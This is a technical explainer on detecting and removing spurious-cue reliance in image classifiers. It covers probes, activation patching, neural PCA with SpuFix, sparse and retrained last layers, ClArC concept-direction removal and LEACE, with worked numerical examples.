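Once the classifier has failed such a test, the usual way to look for arms in its activations is with a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a layer's activations as its input. If a probe can distinguish photographs with arms from photographs without them, the layer represents arms, but the dumbbell score may not depend on them.

Suppose the illustrative classifier had a fourth activation, for bare skin, that was 4.0 whenever an arm was in view and zero otherwise. Its weight is zero for "dumbbell" and positive for "Band Aid", another ImageNet class. A probe could detect arms perfectly from this activation alone, but the activation adds 0 × 4.0 = 0 to the dumbbell logit. A probe could also detect arms from a direction that mixes many neurons, but moving along that direction doesn't change the logit if the "dumbbell" weights cancel out along it.

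In *Representation Is Not Reliance*, Gröbner, Arnold and Clement (2026) compared two models to study the difference between representing a cue and relying on it. They trained one on biased images and used automated concept discovery to find the local visual patterns that carried the shortcut. They then looked for the same patterns in a model trained without the bias, and found that the patterns were still present and easy to separate from the rest of the image. When they restored the biased mix of test images, the patterns predicted the class again, which shows that a pattern's predictive value can come from the test images. In a further experiment, weakening the image regions that carried the shortcut changed how much the predictions relied on it.

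Probes can also mislead in the other direction, by picking up something that merely accompanies the cue. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) measured this with a classifier of skin lesions, using test sets in which the correlation between an artificial microscope lens and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94. The classifier had never seen the lens in training, so the lens's correct importance was zero in every test set. The probe's score for the lens still rose to as much as 12% of the total for 18 concepts, about twice what it would be if all the concepts scored equally.

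Their own method, ICON, considers all the concepts together, dividing the variation in a layer's activations among them and assigning any shared part to the strongest contributor. In the last two layers, ICON attributed less than 1% of the variation to the lens. In a second classifier, trained on data where 40% of melanomas had the lens, the lens's share remained large all the way to the logits. ICON is therefore a better screen than a probe, but it only observes the network, and establishing an effect requires changing something inside it.

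Scores based on concept directions aren't a safe substitute either. TCAV, the best known, measures how sensitive a class score is to a small shift along a concept's direction. Tokas and colleagues compared its ranking of concepts with the effect of blacking out each concept in the image. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the rank correlation was 0.19 to 0.32 on CelebA and 0.03 to 0.12 on a collection of everyday scenes. Black patches are an imperfect standard, but correlations this low are hard to explain by the patches alone.

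### Swapping activations between matched images

Activation swapping, usually called activation patching, tests whether particular activations affect a network's output. Researchers run the network on two images that differ in one respect and save the activations from both runs. They then run it on the first image again, but replace some of its activations at one layer with those from the second image and let the remaining layers compute as usual. If the output moves towards the second image's output, the replaced activations affect the answer. Setting activations to zero is simpler, but the network may never produce those zeros on a real image, whereas swapped values come from an actual run.

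*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) used both swapping and probes on a vision transformer that counts black squares and rectangles. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and keeps a list of activations, called a token, for each patch. The network computes its answer from an additional token, which combines information from the whole image. It has 12 layers and learned to count from one to ten without error, using 1,000 synthetic images for training and testing.

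In the basic experiment, one image contained two objects and the other contained only the first. Huang and Chang swapped one token at a time, at each layer, and recorded the difference between the logits for "2" and "1". Separately, they trained probes to predict the total count from single tokens.

| Token | Layers | Could a probe read the count? | Did swapping change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
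| Object present in both images | Middle | Poorly | Yes |
| Object present in both images | Final | Yes, over 90% accuracy | No |
| Whole-image token | Middle | Yes, about 90% accuracy | No |
| Whole-image token | Final | Yes | Yes |

The middle-layer result for the object is surprising because both images show the same object in the same place. Its token must have contained information about the rest of the scene that the network used, even though the probe could barely decode it. In the final layers, the probe could easily decode the count from the token, but the network no longer used it.

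Huang and Chang saw the same patterns in 20 pairs of images. The swaps gave less clear results with more objects. In one test with four objects, moving up to three object tokens into an image with a single object never raised the model's answer to four. The experiment covers only one small network on artificial images, but one clear case is enough to show that a probe can't replace a test of whether a feature affects the model's output.

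For the dumbbell, the two images would be the held dumbbell and its partner without the arm. Wang and Lu express the result of such a swap as a fraction:

share removed = (original logit − logit after the swap) / (original logit − logit without the cue)

Suppose replacing the activations in the arm's region at some layer lowers the illustrative logit from 5.4 to 3.6, while removing the arm from the photograph lowers it to 3.0. The replacement then removes 1.8/2.4, or 75%, of the arm's effect. Even if the share were near zero, the classifier might still rely on the arm, because information about it may have spread to the activations for other parts of the image by that layer, as it did in the counting network. The share depends on the layer, which matters later for deciding how deep in the network to edit.

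### Narrowing the search to features

At the last layer, the features can be located by calculating each activation's contribution to the arm's effect, which is its weight for "dumbbell" times the difference between its values in the two photographs. In the illustrative classifier, the forearm activation contributes 0.8 × (3.0 − 0) = 2.4, which is the whole effect, and the bare-skin activation contributes nothing. In a real network, one would average these products over many pairs of photographs and rank all 2,048 activations by their averages.

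In earlier layers, a feature's effect passes through further computation, so measuring it requires swapping the feature's value and rerunning the network. A practical approach is to swap all of a layer's activations first, then only those in the region of the arm, and then single neurons or directions within that region. The swap should also work in reverse. If a feature carries the arm's influence, copying its value from the held dumbbell into the run without an arm should raise the dumbbell logit. The photographs with and without the water bottle again serve as a control, since swapping the same feature between them should have very little effect.

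The features with the largest effects in one set of photographs rank highest partly by chance, so their effects should be checked on a second set. Swapping one feature at a time can also miss features that carry the same signal. For example, two neurons might both respond to forearms, and a neuron in the next layer might take the higher of their two values. If both values are 3.0, replacing either one with zero leaves the next neuron's value unchanged, but replacing both reduces it to zero. It is therefore worth swapping likely features in groups as well as one at a time.

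## Cutting the cue's contribution at the last layer

The last layer is the simplest place to edit because each logit there is a sum of feature contributions. Subtracting the arm features' contribution from the dumbbell logit leaves the features themselves unchanged, so other classes can still use them. Similarly, removing the contribution of water jets from the fireboat logit would still let them count as evidence for "fountain".

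One activation may respond to both forearms and handles, and an arm may slightly raise hundreds of activations. Neuhaus and colleagues therefore regroup the sum into terms that a person can recognise more easily, a method they call neural PCA.

### Regrouping the logit

PCA, or principal component analysis, is a standard statistical technique. It takes a cloud of points and finds the direction in which they spread out most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining spread, and so on. Neural PCA does this separately for each class:

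1. Run the network on every training photograph of the class, and multiply each activation of the layer below the logits by its weight for the class. For each photograph this gives a list of products, p = (w₁a₁, …, wₙaₙ). Together with the constant b, the products add up to the logit.
2. Average these lists over the class to get p̄, and subtract p̄ from each list.
3. Find the principal directions v₁ to vₙ of the differences. Each direction is itself a list of n numbers, scaled to length 1.
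4. For any photograph, measure how far p − p̄ extends along each direction, and convert the result into logit points by multiplying it by the sum of the direction's entries:

αₗ = (sum of the entries of vₗ) × (vₗ · (p − p̄))

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. The number αₗ is the contribution of component l. Since the directions together cover the whole space, the regrouping is exact:

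logit = (sum of the entries of p̄ + b) + α₁ + α₂ + … + αₙ

The part in brackets is a constant, equal to the average logit of the class's training photographs.

Multiplying by the weights before PCA removes whatever the class doesn't use, so the bare-skin activation in the earlier example would not contribute to any dumbbell component.

Each contribution averages zero over the class's training photographs. If most of them contain the cue, a photograph without it tends to get a negative contribution, which lowers the class's score. In an example from the supplement by Neuhaus and colleagues, one component for the class "racket" responds to tennis courts and players. Its contribution ranged from −3.1 to 2.1 in five training photographs picked at random. The network gave "racket" a probability of 93% and 97% in the two photographs with a positive contribution, and 12%, 38% and 62% in the three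 with a negative one. Five photographs are weak evidence, but we would expect this pattern if the network tends to miss rackets away from the court.

PCA can only find what varies within a class. If every dumbbell in the training set had an equally visible arm, the arm's effect would be part of the constant, and no component would show it.

### Screening the components by eye

Neuhaus and colleagues used a ResNet-50, a common type of network, trained to withstand small malicious changes to its input. This training lowers accuracy (57.4% on ImageNet, compared with 81.2% for an ordinary ResNet-50 in the same study), but it makes activation maximization produce recognisable pictures instead of noise.

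Looking at 2,048 components for each of 1,000 classes would take too long, so the team kept the 128 components with the most variance in each class. For each one, they generated a picture by starting from plain grey and adjusting the image to raise that component's contribution. They then kept the ten components whose pictures the network most confidently assigned to the class. If one of these pictures shows a bird feeder and no bird, the feeder is very probably a harmful cue.

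For each component, a researcher looked at the picture, the five training photographs with the largest contributions, and heatmaps for all six images. The researcher marked a component as spurious only if the picture mainly showed something other than the object, the five photographs consistently showed the same thing, and the heatmaps lay mostly off the object. The review took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total, and the researcher marked 337 components. A second person rejected 15 of them, which left 322 spurious components in 233 classes.

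Singla and Feizi had earlier found more cues, 630 in 357 classes, but they used looser criteria. They also examined single neurons, which often duplicated one another. For "badger", three of the top five neurons responded most strongly to the same five photographs. Principal directions are at right angles, so they overlap less. When Neuhaus and colleagues applied neural PCA to Singla and Feizi's own network, one of the top five components for "hummingbird" corresponded to the bird feeder, but none of the top five neurons did.

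The screening depends on a person recognising the cue, so it is probably much better at finding feeders and flags than at finding a slight colour shift from a scanner.

### Scoring reliance with cue-only photographs

The 75 photographs of athletes without dumbbells belong to a larger test set, Spurious ImageNet, which has 75 cue-only photographs for each of 100 classes. Neuhaus and colleagues compare each cue-only photograph with every ImageNet test photograph of the same class. The AUC (area under the curve) for a class is the share of these pairs in which the network gives the photograph with the object the higher probability for the class. The mAUC is the mean AUC over the 100 classes.

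A network that doesn't rely on the cues should have an mAUC close to 1, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The robust ResNet-50 had an mAUC of 0.630. Its AUC for "flagpole" was 0.279, so it usually gave a higher flagpole score to an image of an American flag without a pole than to an image of a flagpole.

Other networks trained only on the 1,000-class ImageNet scored between 0.651 and 0.882. Pretraining on ImageNet-21k, a larger dataset with separate classes for flags and bird feeders, raised the score of one large network, ConvNeXt-L, from 0.803 to 0.910.

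A classifier can have a high AUC and still raise many false alarms, because the AUC is computed by comparing probabilities, regardless of which class the model predicts. The pretrained ConvNeXt-L had an AUC of 0.93 for "quill", yet it labelled more than 70% of the cue-only photographs, which show handwriting, as "quill". It therefore makes sense to report the false alarm rate as well. The AUC is also a poor measure of misses, since the test set doesn't separate objects with the cue from objects without it.

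### Subtracting only what the cue adds

The repair, SpuFix, changes the logit of each affected class by a simple rule:

new logit = logit − (sum of max(αₗ, 0) over the class's spurious components)

SpuFix removes a spurious component's contribution to the logit when it is positive and leaves it unchanged when it is negative. SpuFix does not change the weights, and the only extra work is computing a few contributions for each photograph.

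The table applies the rule to new illustrative numbers for the dumbbell, with one component for the object, one for the arm, and a constant of 1. (In a real network the constant would be higher and the object's contributions lower, but the totals would be the same.) The last column shows a different edit, which sets the arm's contribution to zero whether positive or negative.

| Photograph | Object | Arm | Dumbbell logit | Highest rival | After SpuFix | Arm set to zero |
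|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm alone | 0.5 | 4 | 5.5, false alarm | 4 | 1.5, correct | 1.5, correct |
| Dumbbell alone | 5 | −1 | 5, miss | 5.5 | 5, miss | 6, correct |
| Barbell on the floor | 4 | −1 | 4, correct | 4.5 | 4, correct | 5, false alarm |

SpuFix corrects the false alarm but not the miss, because it leaves negative contributions unchanged and the dumbbell without an arm still loses a point for the missing arm. Setting the contribution to zero, its average for the class, restores that point and corrects the miss. But it also adds a point to every other photograph without an arm, so the barbell becomes a false alarm.

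Neuhaus and colleagues leave negative contributions alone because they think these have a different meaning. The opposite end of an arm direction, for example, might respond to a plain studio background rather than a missing arm. Their caution is reasonable, but they report no test of the two-sided edit, and the racket photographs suggest that it might reduce misses.

SpuFix never raises a logit, so it can correct a misclassified image only by lowering the logit of the wrongly predicted class. This could correct images of bees on a feeder that classifiers label "hummingbird", if removing the feeder's contribution leaves "bee" with the highest logit.

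### Results and transfer to other networks

On the robust ResNet-50, SpuFix raised the mAUC from 0.630 to 0.763 and lowered ImageNet accuracy from 57.4% to 56.8%. The AUC rose for 95 of the 100 classes, and by at least 0.1 for 49 of them. For "bookshop", where the cue is a storefront, the AUC rose from 0.332 to 0.932. Neuhaus and colleagues argue that some of the lost accuracy had come from using the cue to classify images that don't show the object, since cropping removes the object from some test photographs of pucks and balance beams.

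The same component contributions helped to select the photographs in Spurious ImageNet, which could make the repair look more effective than it is. A fairer test uses thirty photographs of feeders, flags and canals that the team collected without consulting any model. False alarms on these fell from 21 to 7. ImageNet has no class for flags, so any label for them would be wrong. Before the repair, the network labelled seven of the flags "flagpole"; afterwards, it labelled five of those "parachute" and two as ties.

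SpuFix can also work on a network that nobody has screened. For each spurious component, one runs the class's training photographs through both networks and looks for the direction in the new network that varies most closely with the component's contribution in the old one:

direction = sum of α × (p − p̄) over the photographs, scaled to length 1

Here α comes from the old network, and p and p̄ come from the new one. Photographs that show the cue strongly therefore count most, and the method needs no new labels. If a class has several spurious components, their matched directions may overlap, so a least-squares fit divides the contribution among them before the subtraction.

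| Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | mAUC before | mAUC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50, screened by hand | 57.4% | 56.8% | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| Singla and Feizi's robust ResNet-50 | 57.9% | 57.2% | 0.651 | 0.764 |
| ConvNeXt-L, ImageNet only | 84.8% | 84.8% | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| VOLO-D5, ImageNet only | 87.1% | 87.1% | 0.882 | 0.907 |
| ConvNeXt-L, pretrained on ImageNet-21k | 87.0% | 87.0% | 0.910 | 0.913 |
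| EVA-Giant, pretrained on a large mixed collection | 89.8% | 89.8% | 0.919 | 0.925 |

The large networks lost at most 0.1 percentage points of accuracy, and two smaller ResNet-50 variants lost 0.4. The gains were also small. SpuFix closed 36% of the gap to a perfect mAUC in the network the team had screened, but only 8% in the ImageNet-only ConvNeXt-L. Transferring the repair between the two robust networks worked nearly as well as the original repair, so the matching procedure seems sound. In very different networks, a single matched direction probably captures only part of the cue. Screening such a network directly might work better, but activation maximization would need stronger constraints to produce readable images.

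### Using fewer features in the first place

Another approach is to replace the last layer with one that uses so few activations that a person can look at all of them. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, keep the rest of the network fixed and fit new weights by minimising

prediction error + λ × [(1 − γ)/2 × (sum of squared weights) + γ × (sum of absolute weights)]

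This is the elastic net, a method from statistics. The penalty on absolute values pushes many weights to exactly zero. A larger λ leaves fewer nonzero weights, and γ sets the balance between the two penalties.

On ImageNet, the sparse layer needed only 20 to 30 activations per class. Accuracy fell from 74.0% to 72.2%, a larger drop than SpuFix causes on most networks. With only the ten largest weights for each class, the sparse layer still reached 69.8%, while the ordinary layer fell to 58.5%. The top features of an ordinary layer can therefore be a misleading guide to how it classifies images.

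To test whether people understood the sparse layer better than the ordinary one, Wong and colleagues showed annotators pictures of five features for an unnamed class, along with each feature's weight. The annotators then guessed which of three photographs the network would score highest for that class. They were right 63% of the time for the sparse layer and 36% for the ordinary one, while random guessing would give 33%.

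Annotators also described what the features responded to and judged whether it was part of the object. They marked chain-link fences as a spurious cue for "ballplayer" and water as one for "snorkel". When the researchers edited these cues into photographs of other things, the sparse layer's prediction changed to the class associated with the cue.

Wong and colleagues found that setting one activation to zero in each case would correct more than 30% of the sparse layer's errors. This shows how concentrated the evidence is, but it isn't yet a way to repair the classifier. Choosing the activation requires knowing that a particular answer is wrong, and zeroing that activation for every photograph could create new errors.

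A sparse layer trained on biased photographs will tend to keep its weight on the arm feature, because the arm still helps predict the label. Sparsity makes this weight easier to find, but someone still has to remove it.

The same study found an overcorrection in a text classifier. Other researchers had retrained it to stop treating mentions of religion and nationality as signs of toxic language, but it then treated them as signs of harmless language. Adding the word "christianity" to toxic sentences made the version with a sparse last layer classify them as non-toxic 74% of the time. A repaired dumbbell classifier should likewise be checked to make sure it doesn't treat an arm as evidence against dumbbells.

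### Retraining the last layer on balanced photographs

The new weights can be learned instead of chosen by hand if one has photographs in which the cue no longer predicts the class. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) do this with deep feature reweighting (DFR), described in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They train a network in the usual way, then replace its last layer with one trained on a small set containing equal numbers of photographs from every combination of class and cue. The earlier layers stay fixed.

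In a balanced set, arms are as common without dumbbells as with them, so a positive weight on the forearm no longer reduces the error, and the classifier has to rely on other features. In the earlier example with three activations, training might raise the plate weight from 1.5 to 2.0 and lower the forearm weight to zero. A dumbbell would then score 4.0 both in a hand and on the floor, above the rival scores of 3.2 and 3.6, and an arm alone would score −1.0. All three answers would be correct, which neither change achieved separately.

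For Waterbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues took the balanced set from the validation photographs, which gave them at most 133 from each group. With so few photographs and 2,048 activations, a new layer could easily fit chance patterns in the sample. They therefore penalised the absolute values of the weights, as Wong and colleagues do, and averaged the weights of layers trained on ten random balanced subsets.

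| Test set | Measure | Ordinary training | DFR | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Worst group | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| Waterbirds | Average | 98.1% | 94.2% | 93.5% |
| CelebA | Worst group | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| CelebA | Average | 95.3% | 91.3% | 92.9% |

Group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues proposed along with Waterbirds, trains the whole network and gives extra weight to whichever group is doing worst. It needs a cue label for every training photograph. DFR needs cue labels only for the validation set and performs as well with a small fraction of the computation. The averages weight groups by their training proportions, in which the cue is usually right, so they should fall somewhat when a network stops using the cue.

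DFR can address both false alarms and misses, while SpuFix mostly can't address misses. But DFR needs counterexamples, such as images of dumbbells on the floor and of arms without dumbbells, and these are often scarce.

Retraining the last layer has limits on larger problems. Kirichenko and colleagues tried to reduce an ImageNet network's reliance on texture by retraining it on photographs that a style-transfer program had repainted. When shape and texture pointed to different classes, the original network classified the image by shape 21% of the time. Retraining only the last layer raised this to 34%, while training the whole network on the repainted photographs raised it to 81%. Both retrained networks lost more than ten points of accuracy on ordinary photographs.

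### Why the object features often survive

A new last layer can only help if the layers below it already compute something useful about the object. One might expect biased training to prevent this, since a network that can get by on backgrounds has little need to learn about birds. Kirichenko and colleagues tested the idea by varying how often the background matched the bird in Waterbirds training, and then testing each network on birds against plain grey:

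| Training photographs with a matching background | Worst group, ordinary test | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

Even the network trained without any mismatched backgrounds recognised birds almost as well as the others once the background was removed. The logits for a collage were also close to the sum of the logits for the bird and the background separately. This is encouraging for methods like SpuFix, which assume that subtracting the cue's share leaves the rest unchanged.

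But all these networks had started from ImageNet weights, and ImageNet contains many birds. A second experiment used small networks without pretraining. The top half of each image showed a handwritten 0 or 1, which served as the cue, and the bottom half showed a harder picture, which determined the class. When the digit matched the class in every training image, the networks misclassified every image in the worst group. A new last layer trained on balanced images still classified the bottom pictures with high accuracy when they were digits or clothes, but not when they were cars and trucks. When the digit didn't match the class in 1% or 5% of the training images, the new last layer did nearly as well on all three kinds of picture as a network trained without the cue.

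Painting the top half of these images black removed the cue, but the network could still treat the black area as evidence for a 1, because a 1 has fewer white pixels than a 0. Similarly, a missing arm may count as evidence against a dumbbell.

Later studies mostly support the finding, with qualifications. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, report that ordinary training produces features about as good as those from methods designed to resist spurious cues, but that the architecture and pretraining make a large difference. When Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, trained a smaller network on Waterbirds from scratch, DFR reached only 73.3% on the minority groups, compared with 67.4% for ordinary training. The 92.9% in the original study probably depended heavily on ImageNet pretraining. Chew and Wang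 also found that part of the cue's influence remains after DFR, because the network mixes the object and the cue in the same activations before the last layer.

Networks may learn both the cue and the object but favour the cue because they learn it sooner. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026), the cue's contribution to the logit settles much sooner than the object's. The paper proves that this happens early in training in a simplified model, provided that the cue is simple enough and correlates strongly enough with the class. The object features can still develop later, but by then the cue already dominates the output.

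The balance of the new data matters more than the retraining. Some earlier work reported gains even when the photographs used to retrain the last layer were as biased as the original ones. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, varied the balance of both the original and retraining sets and found significant gains only when the retraining set was better balanced. At any given balance, retraining the last layer gave about the same worst-group accuracy as training the whole network. This again suggests that the biased networks had learned most of what they needed about the object.

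In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied DFR to medical data and concluded that it can improve performance on the worst group but leaves the network susceptible to spurious cues. The network may also lack the object features altogether, as with the ice-hockey puck.

A fairly easy way to check whether a dumbbell classifier has learned enough about dumbbells is to train a new last layer on balanced photographs and test it on held-out photographs of dumbbells on the floor. If the classifier still misses most of them despite a reasonable number of training examples, the object features are probably too weak, and the repair has to change earlier layers.

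## Removing a concept direction from the activations

The repairs in the previous section change how the final layer uses its activations. Another approach edits the activations themselves, at that layer or an earlier one. It treats the cue as a concept direction, the direction in which a layer's activations shift when, for example, an arm comes into view. Removing the part of the activations that lies along that direction keeps information about the arm from reaching any later layer, even if hundreds of neurons each responded to it slightly. The main risk is losing evidence for the dumbbell, some of which may lie along the same direction.

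### Estimating the direction

To estimate a concept direction, one runs photographs with the cue and photographs without it through the network and compares the activations. The older method trains a linear classifier, usually a support vector machine, to tell the two sets apart, as a probe does, and uses its list of weights as the direction. Kim and colleagues, who introduced TCAV in 2018, named this direction a concept activation vector (CAV). The name now also covers directions that come from the difference of means:

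direction = mean activations with the cue − mean activations without it

Pahde and colleagues call this version a pattern CAV. They write it as the covariance between the activations and a cue label of 0 or 1, divided by the label's variance, which gives the same result.

The two methods can give different results. For example, in a layer with two neurons, one unit of arm might shift the activations by (1, 0) and one unit of dumbbell by (0.6, 0.8). Each photograph contains either zero or two units of arm and either zero or three units of dumbbell. A photograph of a dumbbell on the floor then has activations (1.8, 2.4), and one of a dumbbell in a hand has (3.8, 2.4).

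The first neuron alone is a poor arm detector, because a dumbbell raises its activation to 1.8, almost as high as the 2.0 for an arm. A linear classifier does much better with the weights (0.8, −0.6), which cancel the dumbbell's effect. The weighted sum is 1.6 for every photograph with an arm and 0 for every photograph without one. But an arm shifts the activations in the direction (1, 0), which differs from the direction of these weights.

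Suppose the weights of the dumbbell logit are (0.6, 0.8), the same as the dumbbell direction. A dumbbell on the floor scores 3.0, and one in a hand scores 4.2. Removing the arm classifier's direction (0.8, −0.6) from the activations changes neither score, because that direction is perpendicular to the logit's weights. The arm would still add 1.2 to the score, even though the removed direction detects arms very well.

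In *Reactive Model Correction*, Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) compared both estimates with the measured shift in activations. They added a green box to computer-generated pictures of birds and recorded how the activations of a small network, ResNet-18, shifted. They then compared this shift with each estimate using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity was 0.82 for the difference of means and 0.10 for the linear classifier. For bright reflections pasted onto photographs of skin lesions, the figures were 0.62 and 0.34. All four were lower when the team estimated the directions from ordinary subsets of the data instead of matched pairs.

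Matched pairs help because a difference of means includes everything that differs on average between the two sets. Suppose a dumbbell appears in 90% of the illustrative photographs with an arm and 10% of those without. The difference of means is then (3.44, 1.92) instead of (2, 0). Its cosine similarity with the dumbbell direction is 0.914, compared with 0.6 for the true arm direction. If matched pairs are unavailable, an alternative is to compare photographs within a single class, such as dumbbells with and without arms.

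### Projecting the direction out

P-ClArC, short for projective class artifact compensation, is the simplest way to remove a direction. Anders and colleagues introduced it in 2022. It replaces the activations a of every photograph as follows:

new activations = a − v (v · (a − m))

Here v is the concept direction, scaled to length 1, and m is the mean activation of photographs without the cue. The dot product measures how far a photograph's activation is from that mean along v, and the formula subtracts that much of v. All photographs then have the same value along v, and the components perpendicular to v don't change. The later layers then run as usual.

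In the two-neuron example, let v be (1, 0) and, for simplicity, let m be zero. Removing v gives both dumbbell photographs activations of (0, 2.4) and a score of 0.8 × 2.4 = 1.92, so the arm no longer affects the score. But the score for the dumbbell on the floor has fallen 36%, from 3.0 to 1.92, even though that photograph contains no arm.

This share is the squared cosine of the angle between the arm direction and the dumbbell direction, here 0.6² = 0.36. A cosine of 0.3 would cost only 9% of the evidence, while the badly estimated direction with a cosine of 0.914 would cost 84%. The rule assumes that the logit's weights point along the dumbbell direction. For any other weights w and a dumbbell direction d, the share lost is

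(w · v)(v · d) / (w · d)

The loss is zero if w is perpendicular to v, but then the logit didn't rely on the arm direction in the first place.

Using the true cue-free mean for m doesn't restore the lost evidence. If half of the photographs without arms show a dumbbell, m has a value of 0.9 along v, which adds 0.54 to every score. Dumbbells then score 2.46 and photographs without one score 0.54, so the difference is still 1.92. Using the mean does keep the activations closer to the values that the later layers received in training.

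Two random directions in a layer of 2,048 neurons would be almost perpendicular, with a squared cosine of about 1/2,048 on average. Learned features often overlap far more. P-ClArC assumes that photographs without the cue don't vary along v at all, but Bareeva and colleagues found considerable variation. In the skin images, pale skin and white patches, which may both matter for the diagnosis, shifted the activations in the same direction as reflections.

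The damage can add up when there are several cues. Bareeva and colleagues generated pictures of ten bird species and put ten kinds of background object only in the pictures of one species. Removing all ten directions from a ResNet-18 lowered its accuracy on pictures without these objects from 93.3% to 3.6%, which is worse than random guessing.

### Correcting only photographs with the cue

Bareeva and colleagues propose a reactive version, which runs the network once, checks a condition, and removes the direction only if the condition holds. The condition can be that a detector finds the cue, that the network predicts a class associated with it, or both. Here are the illustrative dumbbell scores with a perfect arm detector:

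| Photograph | Original | Direction always removed | Removed only if an arm is detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dumbbell in a hand | 4.20 | 1.92 | 1.92 |
| Dumbbell on the floor | 3.00 | 1.92 | 3.00 |
| Arm alone | 1.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The image of a dumbbell on the floor keeps all the evidence from the dumbbell itself, but the image of a dumbbell in a hand still loses 36% of it. The held dumbbell scores lower than the one on the floor, so an arm in the image now lowers the dumbbell score. If the highest logit among the other classes were 2.5, the classifier would fail to recognize the held dumbbell.

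The linear classifier's weights are still useful for detecting the cue. In the example, the weights (0.8, −0.6) detect the arm perfectly, even though the right direction to remove is (1, 0). Pahde and colleagues likewise recommend using the support vector machine to find images that contain the cue and the difference of means to edit the activations.

Conditioning the edit on the predicted class requires no detector and can protect classes for which the cue's direction is real evidence. Bareeva and colleagues give the example of a network that uses hurdles to recognize horses. The direction for hurdles overlaps with the one for stripes, so the edit should skip any image that the network classifies as a zebra.

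In their first test, they added the green box to a third of the training pictures of one bird species and labelled those pictures as a second species. The resulting ResNet-18 correctly classified 98.8% of pictures without the box and 12.1% of pictures with it. P-ClArC raised accuracy with the box to 100% but lowered accuracy without it to 40.1%. With a detector, accuracy was 97.0% with the box and 97.6% without it, so nearly all the loss on pictures without the box was avoidable. In two other networks, no version of the edit restored accuracy on pictures with the box, evidently because a single direction didn't capture all of the box's effect.

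The team also removed three real cues (band-aids, skin markers and reflections) from networks that classify skin lesions. On images without these cues, P-ClArC lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-18 from 83.3% to 61.0%, while the version with a detector kept it at 83.0%.

The protection depends on the detector, which can miss the cue. When the researchers pasted a reflection onto every test image, one network, VGG16, classified 20.1% correctly. Removing the direction from all images raised its accuracy to 56.8%, but removing the direction only when the detector found a reflection raised accuracy to 27.6%.

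### Fine-tuning around the direction

Two related methods train the network further so that it can learn to rely more on other features and less on the cue. A-ClArC (augmentive ClArC) adds the cue's direction to the activations of training photographs from every class and then fine-tunes the network. For example, if the network uses arms to recognize dumbbells, adding the arm direction to every class makes it less useful for that purpose.

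RR-ClArC (right-reason ClArC) adds a penalty to the training loss:

loss = classification error + λ × (gradient · v)²

The gradient lists how much the class score would change if each activation rose slightly. Its dot product with v is therefore the network's sensitivity to the cue, and λ sets how heavily to penalise that sensitivity. In the two-neuron example, the gradient is the weights (0.6, 0.8), so the sensitivity is 0.6. Fine-tuning could change the weights to (0, 1.25), so that the arm adds nothing and both dumbbells score 1.25 × 2.4 = 3.0. P-ClArC can't recover the lost evidence in this way because it doesn't change the weights. But in a real network, a larger weight on the remaining evidence would also amplify the noise in that evidence.

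Pahde and colleagues compared these methods on medical images with artificial cues. For skin lesions, they added a black circle, like the edge of a microscope's view, to 20% of the melanoma images. They then tested each network on clean images and on images that all had the circle, whatever the diagnosis. The table gives accuracy on clean images, followed by accuracy on images with the circle:

| Repair | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
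|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% / 25% | 87% / 28% | 81% / 27% |
| P-ClArC | 42% / 58% | 82% / 59% | 81% / 30% |
| Reactive P-ClArC | 84% / 59% | 87% / 60% | 81% / 30% |
| RR-ClArC | 82% / 64% | 86% / 76% | 81% / 31% |

In VGG16, P-ClArC halved the accuracy on clean images, but the reactive version avoided almost all of this loss. RR-ClArC did best on images with the circle, which fits the idea that the network needs training to make better use of other evidence. The pattern was similar for endoscopy images with a fake timestamp, where RR-ClArC raised the ResNet-50's accuracy on timestamped images from 62% to 96% and left its accuracy on clean images at 97%.

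In the vision transformer, RR-ClArC reduced the measured sensitivity along the circle's direction from 1.47 to 0.00, but accuracy on images with the circle rose only from 27% to 31%. The sensitivity score and the penalty use the same estimated direction, so a score of zero mainly confirms that fine-tuning minimised the penalty. The circle probably also shifts the activations in other directions, which the network can still use. Penalising sensitivity to the circle's pixels instead raised accuracy with the circle to 59%, but accuracy on clean images fell to 77%. A low sensitivity score, like a low TCAV score, can't replace a test on images with the cue.

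### Preventing linear detection with LEACE

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is mathematically guaranteed to leave activations from which no linear classifier can predict the cue better than a constant guess can. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) prove that this holds exactly when the mean activations with and without the cue are equal.

The proof uses the fact that a linear classifier's average output for a group of photographs equals its output for the group's mean activations. With a convex loss, such as the usual one for training classifiers, replacing a group's outputs with their average never increases the expected loss. So if both groups have the same mean activations, a constant output does at least as well as any linear classifier. If the means differ, however, a small weight along the difference reduces the usual loss.

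Of all the linear edits that make the means equal, LEACE chooses the one that changes the activations least on average:

new activations = a − W⁺PW(a − mean of all activations)

W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. P keeps only the part along the rescaled difference of means, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. For a cue that is either present or absent, this amounts to measuring the cue with weights like a linear classifier's and subtracting it along the difference of means.

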